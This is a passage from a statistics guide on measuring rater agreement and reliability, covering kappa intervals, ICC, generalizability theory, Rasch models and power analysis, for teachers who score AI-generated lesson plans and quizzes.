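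By this formula, narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 2,400 questions when faults are as rare as in the first set, but only about 90 when teachers reject half the questions. Few panels have time to judge 2,400 questions. A quicker option is to add questions with known errors and count how many each teacher catches. The department should report the results for these questions separately, because mixing them in would raise kappa without making the teachers any better at judging questions.

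The simple formula is rough because it treats the expected agreement as if it were known exactly. A fuller formula, which the statistics package SAS uses, gives an interval of −0.03 to 0.77 for the first set. Both formulas produce symmetrical intervals even though kappa can't exceed 1, and both can be misleading in small samples.

A *bootstrap* interval imitates repeated studies instead of assuming symmetry. A computer draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It keeps both teachers' verdicts on each question, calculates kappa and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of those kappas form the interval, which here runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.74. Vierkant, in *A SAS Macro for Calculating Bootstrapped Confidence Intervals About a Kappa Coefficient*, compares the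 methods on 24 items with a weighted kappa of 0.78 and gets a large-sample interval of 0.58 to 0.99 and a bootstrap interval of 0.53 to 0.96.

Zapf and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals and the usual large-sample interval for Fleiss's kappa in 81 simulated situations, with 50 to 200 items and three to ten raters. Bootstrap intervals made by resampling whole items contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The large-sample interval contained it much less often, and they advise against using it. Krippendorff's own bootstrap, which resamples pairs of ratings, contained the true value only about 60% of the time, so Zapf and colleagues replaced it.

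The bootstrap can't supply missing information about a rare category. Only two of the first 100 questions were rejected by both teachers, so 13% of resamples (0.98¹⁰⁰) will contain neither of them. In those resamples kappa is zero or slightly negative, no matter which of the other 98 questions they contain.

With fewer questions, the method can fail completely. Suppose two teachers check 40 questions, and both reject the same one and accept the rest, so kappa is 1. About 36% of resamples will leave out the rejected question, and kappa is then undefined (0 ÷ 0). Vierkant's program drops these resamples. All the others give a kappa of exactly 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. This wrongly implies that the teachers are certain to agree on every question, when the sample contains only one that they rejected.

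These intervals, like the earlier one for average scores, treat the teachers as fixed. Gwet (2008) points out this limitation of the usual formulas in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*. With a panel of two, the choice of raters may well be the larger source of uncertainty.

### The Landis and Koch labels

Many studies translate their coefficient into a word using a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

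| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch call these boundaries "clearly arbitrary". They did not derive them from data or from the consequences of disagreement, but offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 48% of 69 in New Orleans. The kappas calculated from the published counts are 0.21 and 0.30, which are both labelled "fair" even though the neurologists disagreed on more than half of the patients in each city.

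The boundaries also ignore how rare the categories are. The teachers' kappa of 0.37 is "fair" and their kappa of 0.88 for the half-rejected set is "almost perfect", although they may have been equally careful both times. Most studies apply the boundaries to the coefficient without its interval. The simple interval for the kappa of 0.37 runs from −0.12 to 0.86, which covers all six labels.

Applying the labels to AC1 is even worse, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, so changing the coefficient can improve the label without any change in the ratings. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, gives an example from the diagnosis of personality disorders, in which one pair of raters has "moderate" agreement by kappa (0.57) and "substantial" agreement by AC1 (0.76). The paper presents this as a reason to prefer AC1. Vach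 and Gerke argue against applying the labels to AC1 at all. The teachers' verdicts support their argument, since the same 100 pairs show "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

It is more useful to decide in advance how much agreement the purpose requires. For example, the department might let one teacher check questions alone only if a second teacher would confirm at least 80% of the first teacher's rejections.

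### When kappa can't be calculated

*Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (Xia, Yuruk and colleagues, 2026) shows how often these problems occur with competent AI material. GPT-5.1 wrote two feedback messages on each of 207 middle-school students' explanations of a chemistry problem. It used an expert's rubric for one message and, for the other, a rubric it made itself from a general description of how students' explanations develop. Two coders practised on 20 messages until they agreed on everything, then independently scored a random 20% of the full set from 0 to 2 on ten criteria. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 82 messages.

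| Criterion | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible language | 98.8% | 0.66 |
| Clear structure | 97.6% | 0.84 |
| Supportive tone | 89.0% | 0.82 |
| Prompts to reflect | 91.5% | 0.88 |
| Actionable guidance | 97.6% | −0.01 |
| Correctness, responsiveness, alignment with the task | 98.8% each | Not estimable |
| Terminology, engagement with the task | 100% each | Not estimable |

Both coders presumably gave every message the same score for terminology and engagement. Observed and expected agreement are then both 100%, so kappa is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The coders disagreed about one message on each of correctness, responsiveness and alignment. If one coder gave every message full marks on a criterion, the formula gives a kappa of zero, but some software returns no value when one rater has used fewer categories than the other.

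The article prints the kappa for actionable guidance as "01" and labels the agreement "None", so the value is almost certainly −0.01. Two disagreements among 82 messages are enough to produce this value if each coder marked down just one message and the two messages were different. The abstract reports kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 "for estimable dimensions", which excludes actionable guidance.

The kappa of 0.66 for language is just as fragile. The formula gives this value if both coders marked down one message, one of them marked down a second, and the other 80 got full marks from both. Without the message that both marked down, kappa would be zero. Neither −0.01 nor 0.66 is much evidence about the coders, who differed on at most two messages for either criterion.

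Correctness deserves a closer look even though agreement was 98.8%. One coder must have scored a message lower than the other did, yet in the final data all 414 messages have full marks for correctness, and Xia and colleagues report that the coders found no scientific errors. The coders presumably discussed the message and decided it was sound. They may well have been right, but readers would need to see the message to judge for themselves whether it taught false chemistry.

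Readers can also check a published kappa by calculating the expected agreement it implies, which is 1 − (1 − observed agreement) ÷ (1 − kappa). For supportive tone, observed agreement of 89% and a kappa of 0.82 give 1 − 0.11 ÷ 0.18, or 39%, which would require scores spread fairly evenly over the three levels. But the final scores for tone average about 1.9 out of 2, so at least 90% of messages must have full marks, and expected agreement should be more than 80%. Observed agreement of 89% would then give a kappa below 0.4. Either the 82 messages were very different from the rest, or the reported 0.82 was calculated in another way.

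For criteria like these, the counts are more informative than any coefficient. When readers learn that both coders gave full marks to 81 of 82 messages and disagreed about the other, they can see that the coders found almost nothing wrong and that the sample contained too few faults to test whether the coders would recognise one.

### Choosing a coefficient

Evaluators should choose the agreement coefficient before rating starts. Gwet (2019), in *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)*, provides free software that calculates all the main ones, so it would otherwise be easy to try several and report the highest. Evaluators should report the coefficient separately for each criterion, with a confidence interval and the percent agreement.

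| Ratings | Coefficient | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, yes-or-no | Cohen's kappa | All four counts and the agreement on each verdict |
| Two raters, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa | The full table and the agreement on each category |
| Three or more raters, yes-or-no or unordered, no gaps | Fleiss's kappa | Kappa for each pair of raters, a bootstrap interval |
| Any number of raters, some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha | How many items had at least two ratings, and why ratings are missing |
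| Two raters, graded levels | Weighted kappa | The weights, and how often scores differed by one level or more |
| Three or more raters, graded levels | Krippendorff's alpha for ranks or equal steps | Which version, and how often scores matched exactly |
| Nearly every item in one category | Kappa, with AC1 or AC2 only beside it | The number of items in the rare category, and the agreement on it |
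| Every item in one category for at least one rater | None | The counts, and results on items with known faults |
| Numerical scores that the study will average | ICC | The number of raters behind each average |

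## Reliability of scores and how many raters to average

When three teachers score lesson plans from 1 to 5, the science department will probably average their scores. It then needs to know how much the averages depend on the plans and how much on who scored them. The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) measures this as the share of the variance in scores that is due to the plans.

### Consistency and absolute agreement

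Suppose the teachers score four lessons:

| | Lesson 1 | Lesson 2 | Lesson 3 | Lesson 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Teacher B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Teacher C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Lesson mean | 4.67 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 3.17 |

The variance of the lesson means is 1.67 and the variance of the teacher means is 0.33. Taste and chance add nothing, because C is always exactly one point lower than the others. (Both variances divide the summed squares by one less than the number of values, since a few teachers or lessons tend to understate how much teachers or lessons in general differ. For the two teachers earlier whose scores always differed by two points, this correction lowers the materials' share from 44% to 33%.)

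A *consistency* ICC excludes differences in rater severity, so here it is 1.67 ÷ 1.67 = 1.00. An *absolute agreement* ICC includes them as error, so it is 1.67 ÷ (1.67 + 0.33) = 0.83. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a clear gap between them suggests that some raters are stricter than others.

Consistency is the right form for ranking lessons because C's strictness doesn't change their order. The department needs absolute agreement if it sets a pass mark, because C's strictness can then change how many lessons pass. With a pass mark of 3, A and B pass three of the lessons and C passes only two.

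A consistency coefficient suits ranking only when the same teachers score every lesson. If they divide the lessons between them, part of the variance in their severity counts as error even for a ranking, as ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark explain in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*. All of that variance counts as error if no two lessons share a rater.

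### One rater or the average of several

Real scores also contain taste and chance. Suppose the teachers score a larger set of lesson plans, and the variance of a single score is 0.30 from the plans, 0.10 from severity and 0.60 from taste and chance together. Averaging three teachers' scores leaves the 0.30 as it was, because all three scored the same plan, but divides the other two parts by three. That makes four forms of the ICC:

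| Use of the scores | Form | Calculation | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank plans on one teacher's scores | Consistency, one rater: ICC(C,1) | 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.60) | 0.33 |
| Rank plans on the average of three | Consistency, average: ICC(C,k) | 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.60 ÷ 3) | 0.60 |
| Apply a pass mark to one teacher's scores | Agreement, one rater: ICC(A,1) | 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.60) | 0.30 |
| Apply a pass mark to the average of three | Agreement, average: ICC(A,k) | 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 3) | 0.56 |

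Many papers use the older labels that Shrout and Fleiss introduced in *Intraclass correlations* (1979), where ICC(2,1) is absolute agreement for one rater and ICC(3,1) is consistency for one rater.

Software may also ask whether the raters are "random" (a sample of possible raters) or "fixed" (the only raters of interest). In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) explain that the choice doesn't change the formula, but results for fixed raters apply only to those people. Ten Hove and colleagues think raters should seldom, if ever, count as fixed. Their argument suits the department because another teacher could easily have been on the panel, and colleagues who weren't on it will also use the plans.

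### The Spearman-Brown formula

The *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of one rater, r. Set the variance of a single score to 1, so that r of it comes from the material and 1 − r is error. If the raters' errors are unrelated, the errors of k raters add up to a variance of k × (1 − r). Dividing the total by k to get an average divides its variance by k², which leaves (1 − r) ÷ k. The reliability of the average is therefore:

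r ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ k) = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.30, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.90 ÷ 1.60 = 0.56, and the average of five has a reliability of 1.50 ÷ 2.20 = 0.68. Reaching 0.80, a common target, takes ten raters, since nine fall just short.

| Reliability of one rater | Average of three | Average of five | Raters needed for 0.80 |
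|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 16 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 3 |

Raising the reliability of one rater from 0.30 to 0.50, perhaps with a clearer rubric, would save the department six raters.

The formula fails if raters' errors are related. Teachers who discuss their scores first will make some of the same errors, so ten Hove and colleagues insist on calculating the ICC from independent ratings. Shared beliefs are harder to avoid. If nine teachers hold the same mistaken belief, adding a tenth who also holds it raises the calculated reliability without correcting the mistake.

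### Averaged figures that look like single ones

Papers often report the reliability of a panel's average score without making clear that it doesn't describe a single rater. If the average of k raters has reliability R, the reliability of one rater is R ÷ (k − (k − 1)R). A reported 0.75 from five raters therefore becomes 0.75 ÷ (5 − 3) = 0.375 for one rater. On Koo and Li's scale, the panel's reliability is "good" (0.75 to 0.9) but the single rater's is "poor" (below 0.5), even though both come from the same scores.

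*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the average of two when rating consultations with simulated patients. The gap grows with the size of the panel. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated the accuracy of six items, and the ICC was 0.31 for one person and 0.99 for the average of all 265. That average is very stable, but one person's ratings would be a poor guide to it.

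Comparing ICCs for the average of all raters can be unfair when the panels differ in size, even if the ICCs are clearly labelled. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) explains that its ICCs for physics exam answers are of this kind, and reports one set for four human raters and another with an AI added as a fifth. If every rater, including the AI, had a reliability of 0.50, going from four raters to five would raise the ICC from 0.80 to 0.83. A small rise therefore wouldn't show that the AI was better than the human raters.

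The department should report the reliability figure that matches how it will use the scores. If three teachers rate plans for the study but one teacher will approve new plans afterwards, it needs the averaged figure for the study and the single-rater figure for the approvals.

### When the materials are alike

An ICC can fall because the materials differ less, even if the raters are as careful as before. Suppose the department drops the weakest lesson plans, which halves the variance between plans from 0.30 to 0.15, while the variance from severity, taste and chance stays the same. Single-rater agreement falls from 0.30 to 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.18, and the figure for the average of three teachers falls from 0.56 to 0.39. Competent AI materials may well produce low ICCs for this reason.

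Very different materials inflate the ICC. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI judges, left two reference answer sheets out of its ICCs because they were so easy to tell apart that they would have inflated them. Mixing materials from different sources can have the same effect. If half the lesson plans came from a model whose plans were a full point worse on average, the variance between plans would rise by 0.25 and single-rater agreement would rise from 0.30 to 0.44, even though the teachers would be no better at ranking plans from the same model.

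It therefore helps to report the typical error in points as well. For an average of three teachers it is √(0.70 ÷ 3), or 0.48, both before and after the department drops the weak plans. An average of 3.6 is too close to a pass mark of 3.5 to show whether a plan is good enough. Ten Hove and colleagues also suggest that this error may be more informative than an ICC when the scores themselves matter more than the order of the plans.

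### Generalizability theory

The ICC in these examples separates only two named sources of variance, materials and raters. *Generalizability theory* extends the same idea to studies with more sources. A generalizability study first estimates how much variance comes from each source and from their interactions. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of untried designs.

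Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied it to student writing. Thirty US college students of Mandarin each wrote two stories and two emails, for a total of 120 essays. Two trained human raters and seven AI models, all now old, scored every essay from 0 to 6. Here are the parts of the variance that affect how the human raters ranked the students on emails:

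| Cause | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.504 | Some students write better emails than others |
| Student × task | 0.297 | A student does better on one email than on another |
| Student × rater | 0.054 | A rater favours certain students' writing |
| Everything else | 0.088 | Combinations of all three, and chance |

How hard each task was and how strict each rater was don't matter for the ranking, because every student wrote the same emails for the same raters. With T tasks and R raters, the *generalizability coefficient*, which is read like a consistency ICC, is:

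0.504 ÷ (0.504 + 0.297 ÷ T + 0.054 ÷ R + 0.088 ÷ (T × R))

When one rater scores one email per student, the reliability coefficient is 0.53. Using four raters raises it to 0.60, while having one rater score four emails per student raises it to 0.77 with the same number of scores. With a single email, the coefficient can't exceed 0.63 however many raters are added, because they would all be judging the student on the same task.

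The usual correlation between two raters does not show this problem. Song and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between human raters on a single email, which is high because a student who happens to do well on that email looks like a better writer to both raters. The coefficient of 0.53 measures how well one rater's score on one email generalizes to other raters and other emails.

For stories and emails combined, two tasks of each type and two raters gave a coefficient of 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. A single human rater would have needed four tasks of each type to reach 0.80. That is still eight scores per student, but students would have had to write twice as much. These figures are approximate because they come from only 30 students and, for the human scores, only two raters.

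The study measured how reliably people and AI models score essays written by students, so the department can't use the 0.81 to predict how reliably teachers will score AI-written lessons. It can still use the study's method, with AI models in place of students and topics in place of tasks. If a model writes good lessons on some topics and poor ones on others, adding topics will improve a ranking of models more than adding teachers will.

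Song and colleagues also found a case where adding a rater made the scores less reliable. For emails, the average of one human and two AI raters was less reliable than the average of one human and one AI rater. Each rater counted equally, so the second AI rater reduced the human's share of the average from a half to a third. The Spearman-Brown formula can't predict this, because it assumes all the raters are equally reliable.

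### Correcting for severity

If teachers score different plans, a strict teacher can put some plans at a disadvantage. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to Linacre, estimates each rater's severity and allows for it. For each step on the scale, such as from 3 to 4, it assumes that:

log(chance of a 4 ÷ chance of a 3) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold

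The threshold is how hard it generally is to get from a 3 to a 4. Suppose a plan has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0 and the threshold is 0.2. For a lenient teacher with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.3, so a 4 is 3.7 times as likely as a 3. For a strict teacher with a severity of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.3, so a 4 is only 1.3 times as likely. Software finds the qualities, severities and other values that best fit the scores.

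Researchers have begun to apply the model to ratings of AI output. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted it separately to human and AI ratings of summaries. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) used it to separate the quality of summaries from the severity of their raters.

When every teacher scores every plan on every criterion, the model ranks the plans in the same order as their plain averages, so a small crossed panel gains little from it. The model is more useful when each teacher scores only some of the plans, but then the teachers' sets of plans must overlap. If teachers A and B both score some plans, and B and C both score some others, the model can compare A with C through B. If C shares no plans with anyone, the model can't separate C's severity from the quality of the plans C scored.

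Such gaps can appear even in very large data sets. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analysed 142,030 marks from a clinical exam for UK doctors. The full data were connected, but the marks from one pair of consecutive sittings split into 19 groups with no links between them. One way to prevent this is the link design in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, in which raters 1 and 2 both score the first item, raters 2 and 3 both score the next, and so on.

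A single shared item connects two raters but is far too little to compare them precisely. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, stresses that accuracy depends heavily on how many raters and tasks different tests share. The department's comparisons likewise depend on how many plans its raters share. Suppose A and C share ten, and C scores them 0.6 points lower on average. With a variance of 0.60 from taste and chance, the margin of error on that difference is about ±0.7 points, so C may not be stricter at all. Adding 0.6 to all of C's other scores could then introduce more error than it removes.

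Common versions of the model also assume that a rater's severity stays constant, and many assume that all raters are equally consistent, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out.

### Planning the number of raters from a pilot

A pilot is a small trial run with the real rubric and the same kind of raters. Its main use here is to estimate r, the reliability of one rater. Turning the Spearman-Brown formula round then gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability R:

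k = (R ÷ (1 − R)) × ((1 − r) ÷ r)

For a target of 0.80 and an r of 0.30, this is 4 × 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 9.3, which rounds up to ten.

In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) used a pilot to decide how many crowd workers should rate the creativity of each AI drawing. They wanted the average rating to have a reliability of at least 0.75. In the pilot, which had 30 drawings, the reliability of one rater was 0.33, which called for seven raters. Because 30 drawings gave only a rough estimate, they used the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.21, and hired 12 raters for each drawing.

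Their caution paid off. In the main study the average of 12 raters had a reliability of 0.80, which works out at 0.25 for one rater. Seven raters would have reached only about 0.70. (The main figure was for consistency, while the pilot had counted severity as error, so on a like-for-like basis the pilot may have been even further out.)

A small pilot can be further off than that. Suppose three teachers score the pilot lesson plans and the single-rater consistency comes out at 0.30. The standard 95% confidence interval depends on how many plans they scored:

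| Plans in the pilot | 95% interval for one rater | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 to 0.59 | 3 to more than 100 |
| 30 | 0.08 to 0.54 | 4 to nearly 50 |
| 160 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 6 to 16 |

As a rule of thumb, Koo and Li suggest at least 30 varied subjects and three raters, but a pilot of that size would leave the department unsure whether it needs four teachers or almost fifty. Absolute agreement is even harder to estimate, because the pilot has only three teachers from which to judge how much teachers differ in severity.

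In a small study, the ICC can be too imprecise to support a single label. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI graded the same 15 exams more than once. For a drawing question, the ICC between sessions was 0.52, which the paper labels "moderate", with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.80. Koo and Li advise basing the label on the interval, which here ranges from poor to good.

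The pilot plans should also be as varied as those in the main study, and no more so. If the department adds a few terrible plans to check that the teachers are paying attention, it should leave them out when calculating r. Otherwise r will be too high and the main panel too small.

Planning from the lower end of the interval, as Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender did, is sensible when raters are easy to hire. But if the department's pilot of 30 plans gave an r of 0.30, it would need more than 30 teachers, and few schools have that many science teachers. The department could instead rewrite the criteria on which the teachers disagreed most and run the pilot again, or accept a lower reliability and avoid decisions that depend on small differences between plans. If it only wants to compare two AI models, it can average over many plans as well as over teachers, so each plan's score can be less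 reliable.

However many raters it chooses, the department should publish the variance components along with the ICC, as ten Hove and colleagues recommend. A school with five available teachers could then estimate the reliability of its own panel, provided that its teachers and lesson plans are similar to the department's.

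## Comparing two sources of material with few raters

Suppose all three teachers have scored 20 quizzes from model A and 20 from model B, and model A's average is higher. Before recommending model A to other science teachers, the department needs to know whether the result would hold with other quizzes and other teachers. The panel's 120 scores contain much less information about this than 120 independent scores would.

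A quiz with a confusing question will probably get low scores from all three teachers, so those scores partly reflect the same flaw. Similarly, a teacher who dislikes model B's chatty style may mark down all 20 of its quizzes for that reason. Scores that share a cause are *dependent*, but an ordinary significance test assumes independent scores, as if 120 different teachers had each scored a different quiz.

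Psychologists often face the same problem. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of participants who rate photographs of faces from two racial groups. Researchers typically average each participant's ratings of each group and then test the averages, which ignores the possibility that different faces would have given a different result. They warn that this produces far too many false positives, and they think it explains many failed replications. With a small panel, the greater danger is usually ignoring the possibility that different teachers would have given a different result.

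### The variance of the difference

When K raters all score N materials from each of two sources, the variance of the difference between the sources' averages is:

2M/N + 2I/K + 2E/(NK)

M is the variance between materials from the same source. I is the variance in how much more or less each teacher likes a source than teachers in general do. E is the remaining variance, from things such as a teacher's reaction to one quiz or a misread line.

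Each source's average includes N materials, K tastes and N × K remainders, so averaging divides the three variances by those numbers. The 2s are there because both sources' averages are uncertain, and the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances. Severity drops out, as in any comparison with a crossed design. (Judd and colleagues give this formula in a slightly different form, which counts the materials from both sources together.)

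Suppose M = 0.40, I = 0.10 and E = 0.50. With three teachers and 20 quizzes per model, the variance is 0.80 ÷ 20 + 0.20 ÷ 3 + 1.00 ÷ 60 = 0.040 + 0.067 + 0.017 = 0.123, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.35 points. Taste (I) is the smallest of the three components, but it accounts for more than half of the variance because it is averaged over only three teachers.

Treating the 120 scores as independent would give a standard error of only 0.18. If the two models were equally good, a test at the 5% level would then give a significant difference about 30% of the time. For this comparison, the 120 scores give about as much information as 32 independent ones, assuming the teachers are equally strict.

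The department could reduce the standard error in several ways:

| Design | Quizzes per model | Each teacher scores | Total scores | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 teachers | 20 | 40 | 120 | 0.35 |
| 3 teachers, many more quizzes | 200 | 400 | 1,200 | 0.27 |
| 12 teachers | 20 | 40 | 480 | 0.25 |
| 12 teachers in four groups of three | 20 | 10 | 120 | 0.27 |

Using ten times as many quizzes reduces the standard error less than using four times as many teachers, and it takes far more work. With three teachers, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.20 ÷ 3), or about 0.26, however many quizzes they score.

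In the last design, each group of three teachers scores its own ten quizzes, five from each model. This design needs no more scores than the original study, yet it does as well as three teachers scoring 400 quizzes each. Judd and colleagues call it a replication design because each group repeats a small version of the study with new people and new materials. The difficulty is recruiting 12 teachers, although each has only a quarter of the work.

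### These teachers or teachers in general

The taste term, I, belongs in the formula only if the conclusion is about teachers beyond the panel. If a small school's three science teachers are all on the panel, the school can treat them as fixed raters. Their tastes are then part of what the school wants to know, so the taste term drops out and the standard error falls to 0.24. A common analysis averages the three scores for each quiz and compares the two sets of 20 averages. It gives the same standard error, so it supports a conclusion only about these three teachers.

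To draw a conclusion about science teachers in general, the analysis has to treat the three teachers as random raters. The simplest way to do this is to calculate each teacher's average difference between the models. Suppose model A leads by 0.3 points with one teacher, 0.6 with another and 0.9 with the third. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the standard error is 0.3 ÷ √3 = 0.17. The 95% interval is 0.6 ± 4.30 × 0.17, or about −0.15 to 1.35. All three teachers scored model A higher, but the data are compatible with teachers in general slightly preferring model B.

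The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three teachers give a very poor estimate of how much teachers differ. When a standard deviation of 0.3 comes from only three values, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 1.9. If 12 teachers had the same mean and standard deviation, the multiplier would be 2.20 and the interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.79.

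Both intervals apply to other teachers but not to other quizzes, because every teacher's difference comes from the same 40 quizzes. If model A happened to write an unusually good set, all 12 teachers would have rated that set. With M at 0.40 as before, allowing for chance variation between quizzes would widen the 12 teachers' interval to roughly 0.16 to 1.04.

Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, describe how psychologists traditionally dealt with this by running two tests, one on each participant's averages and one on each item's. The department can do the same in a spreadsheet. With the worked variances for the quizzes, a lead of 0.6 passes the test across quizzes (0.6 ± 0.48) but fails the one across the three teachers (0.6 ± 0.75). The lead is therefore good evidence of what these teachers would think of the models' next quizzes, but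 weak evidence of what anyone else would think. Passing both tests would be encouraging but not quite enough, because each test leaves out one source of chance.

### Working out the power in advance

For two independent groups of n materials, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is roughly:

2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the 5% threshold, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of passing it. A comparison of 20 quizzes from each model can detect a difference of about 0.89 standard deviations. With 200 from each, it can detect about 0.28.

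Matching the quizzes by topic makes smaller differences detectable. If the scores of two quizzes on the same topic correlate at r, the smallest detectable difference is multiplied by √(1 − r). With 20 topics and a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 0.89 to 0.63 standard deviations. Brysbaert and Stevens give an equivalent example with people, in which detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations takes either two groups of 99 or 51 people who each experience both conditions. The same comparison would take 198 unmatched quizzes, or 102 quizzes in 51 matched pairs if the correlation is 0.5.

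Researchers also have to state which standard deviation they used. With the variances above, the standard deviation is 1.0 for single scores but 0.75 for averages of three teachers' scores, so a lead of 0.4 points is 0.4 standard deviations of single scores or 0.53 of the averages. Brysbaert and Stevens show a larger gap in data from 1,020 people who each had to recognise 420 words. One kind of hint made people 16 milliseconds faster, which was 0.09 standard deviations of single responses but 0.87 when calculated from each person's averages. Education researchers should therefore also report the difference in points, since averaging more raters can make a standardised effect look larger even when the materials are no better.

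The power formula treats the raters as fixed. For a conclusion about teachers in general, three teachers are so few that even unlimited quizzes would not help much. With I at 0.10, a study with three teachers and unlimited quizzes would have 80% power only if the true difference were about 1.5 points, which is very large on a scale from 1 to 5. Twelve teachers with unlimited quizzes could detect a difference of about 0.4 points. Similarly, Judd and colleagues show that when the number of materials stays fixed, adding participants eventually stops increasing the power.

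Low power also distorts significant results. If model A's true lead is 0.4 points and the three teachers are fixed, the observed lead must be at least 0.48 to be significant, so every significant result in model A's favour overstates its lead.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that small panels were the norm in research on language technology. Of the experiments that compared systems on rating scales in papers from a leading 2019 conference, 57% collected three ratings per item and 69% used 100 items or fewer. Card and colleagues then simulated studies using variances from several large sets of ratings. In typical conditions, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when raters varied little, detecting a difference of a twentieth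 of the scale took ten or more ratings per item.

Card and colleagues' estimates for three raters are probably too optimistic. They counted a difference as detected whenever it exceeded 1.96 standard errors, but the threshold should be higher with so few raters. In the example of three teachers and 40 quizzes, a standard correction raises it to about 2.7 standard errors, which widens the margin of error from ±0.69 to ±0.95 points.

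### Mixed-effects models

A *mixed-effects model* estimates the difference between sources while allowing for chance variation in both raters and materials. For the quizzes, it assumes that:

score = overall average + effect of the source + teacher's severity + teacher's taste for the source + quality of the quiz + remainder

The department wants to know the effect of the source. The model treats the teachers and quizzes as samples, estimates the variance of each, and uses these variances to calculate the standard error. When every teacher scores every quiz, this gives much the same answer as the variance formula. But the model can also handle missing scores, unequal numbers of quizzes and extra information such as the topic.

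A mixed-effects model can still leave out differences in teachers' taste. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the full model is `score ~ source + (source | rater) + (1 | material)`. The term `(source | rater)` lets teachers differ in both severity and taste. If the researchers write `(1 | rater)` instead, teachers can differ only in severity, and the standard error for the example falls from 0.35 to about 0.24. The smaller figure is correct only for conclusions about these three teachers, not teachers in general, so readers should check which terms the model includes.

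Even the full model can't reliably estimate how much teachers' tastes vary from only three raters. With the variances in the example, it would estimate the variance in taste as zero in about 18% of studies by chance, compared with less than 1% if there were 12 teachers. The standard error would then be too small, because the model would treat all teachers as having the same tastes. An estimate of zero from three raters is therefore weak evidence that teachers' tastes are the same. A Bayesian model can instead start from what larger studies found about how much teachers differ, but with three raters the conclusion will depend heavily on that starting assumption.

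### Ordinal models

The usual mixed-effects model also treats scores as ordinary numbers with normally distributed errors. Card and colleagues, who do the same, call this "an imperfect assumption". A quiz can't score above 5, and the step from 4 to 5 may mean more to a teacher than the step from 2 to 3.

An *ordinal model* uses only the order of the scores. It assumes that each teacher has an underlying opinion on a continuous scale, with thresholds that determine whether the opinion is recorded as a 3, a 4 or a 5. In one common version, switching to the better source multiplies the odds of scoring above each threshold by the same factor.

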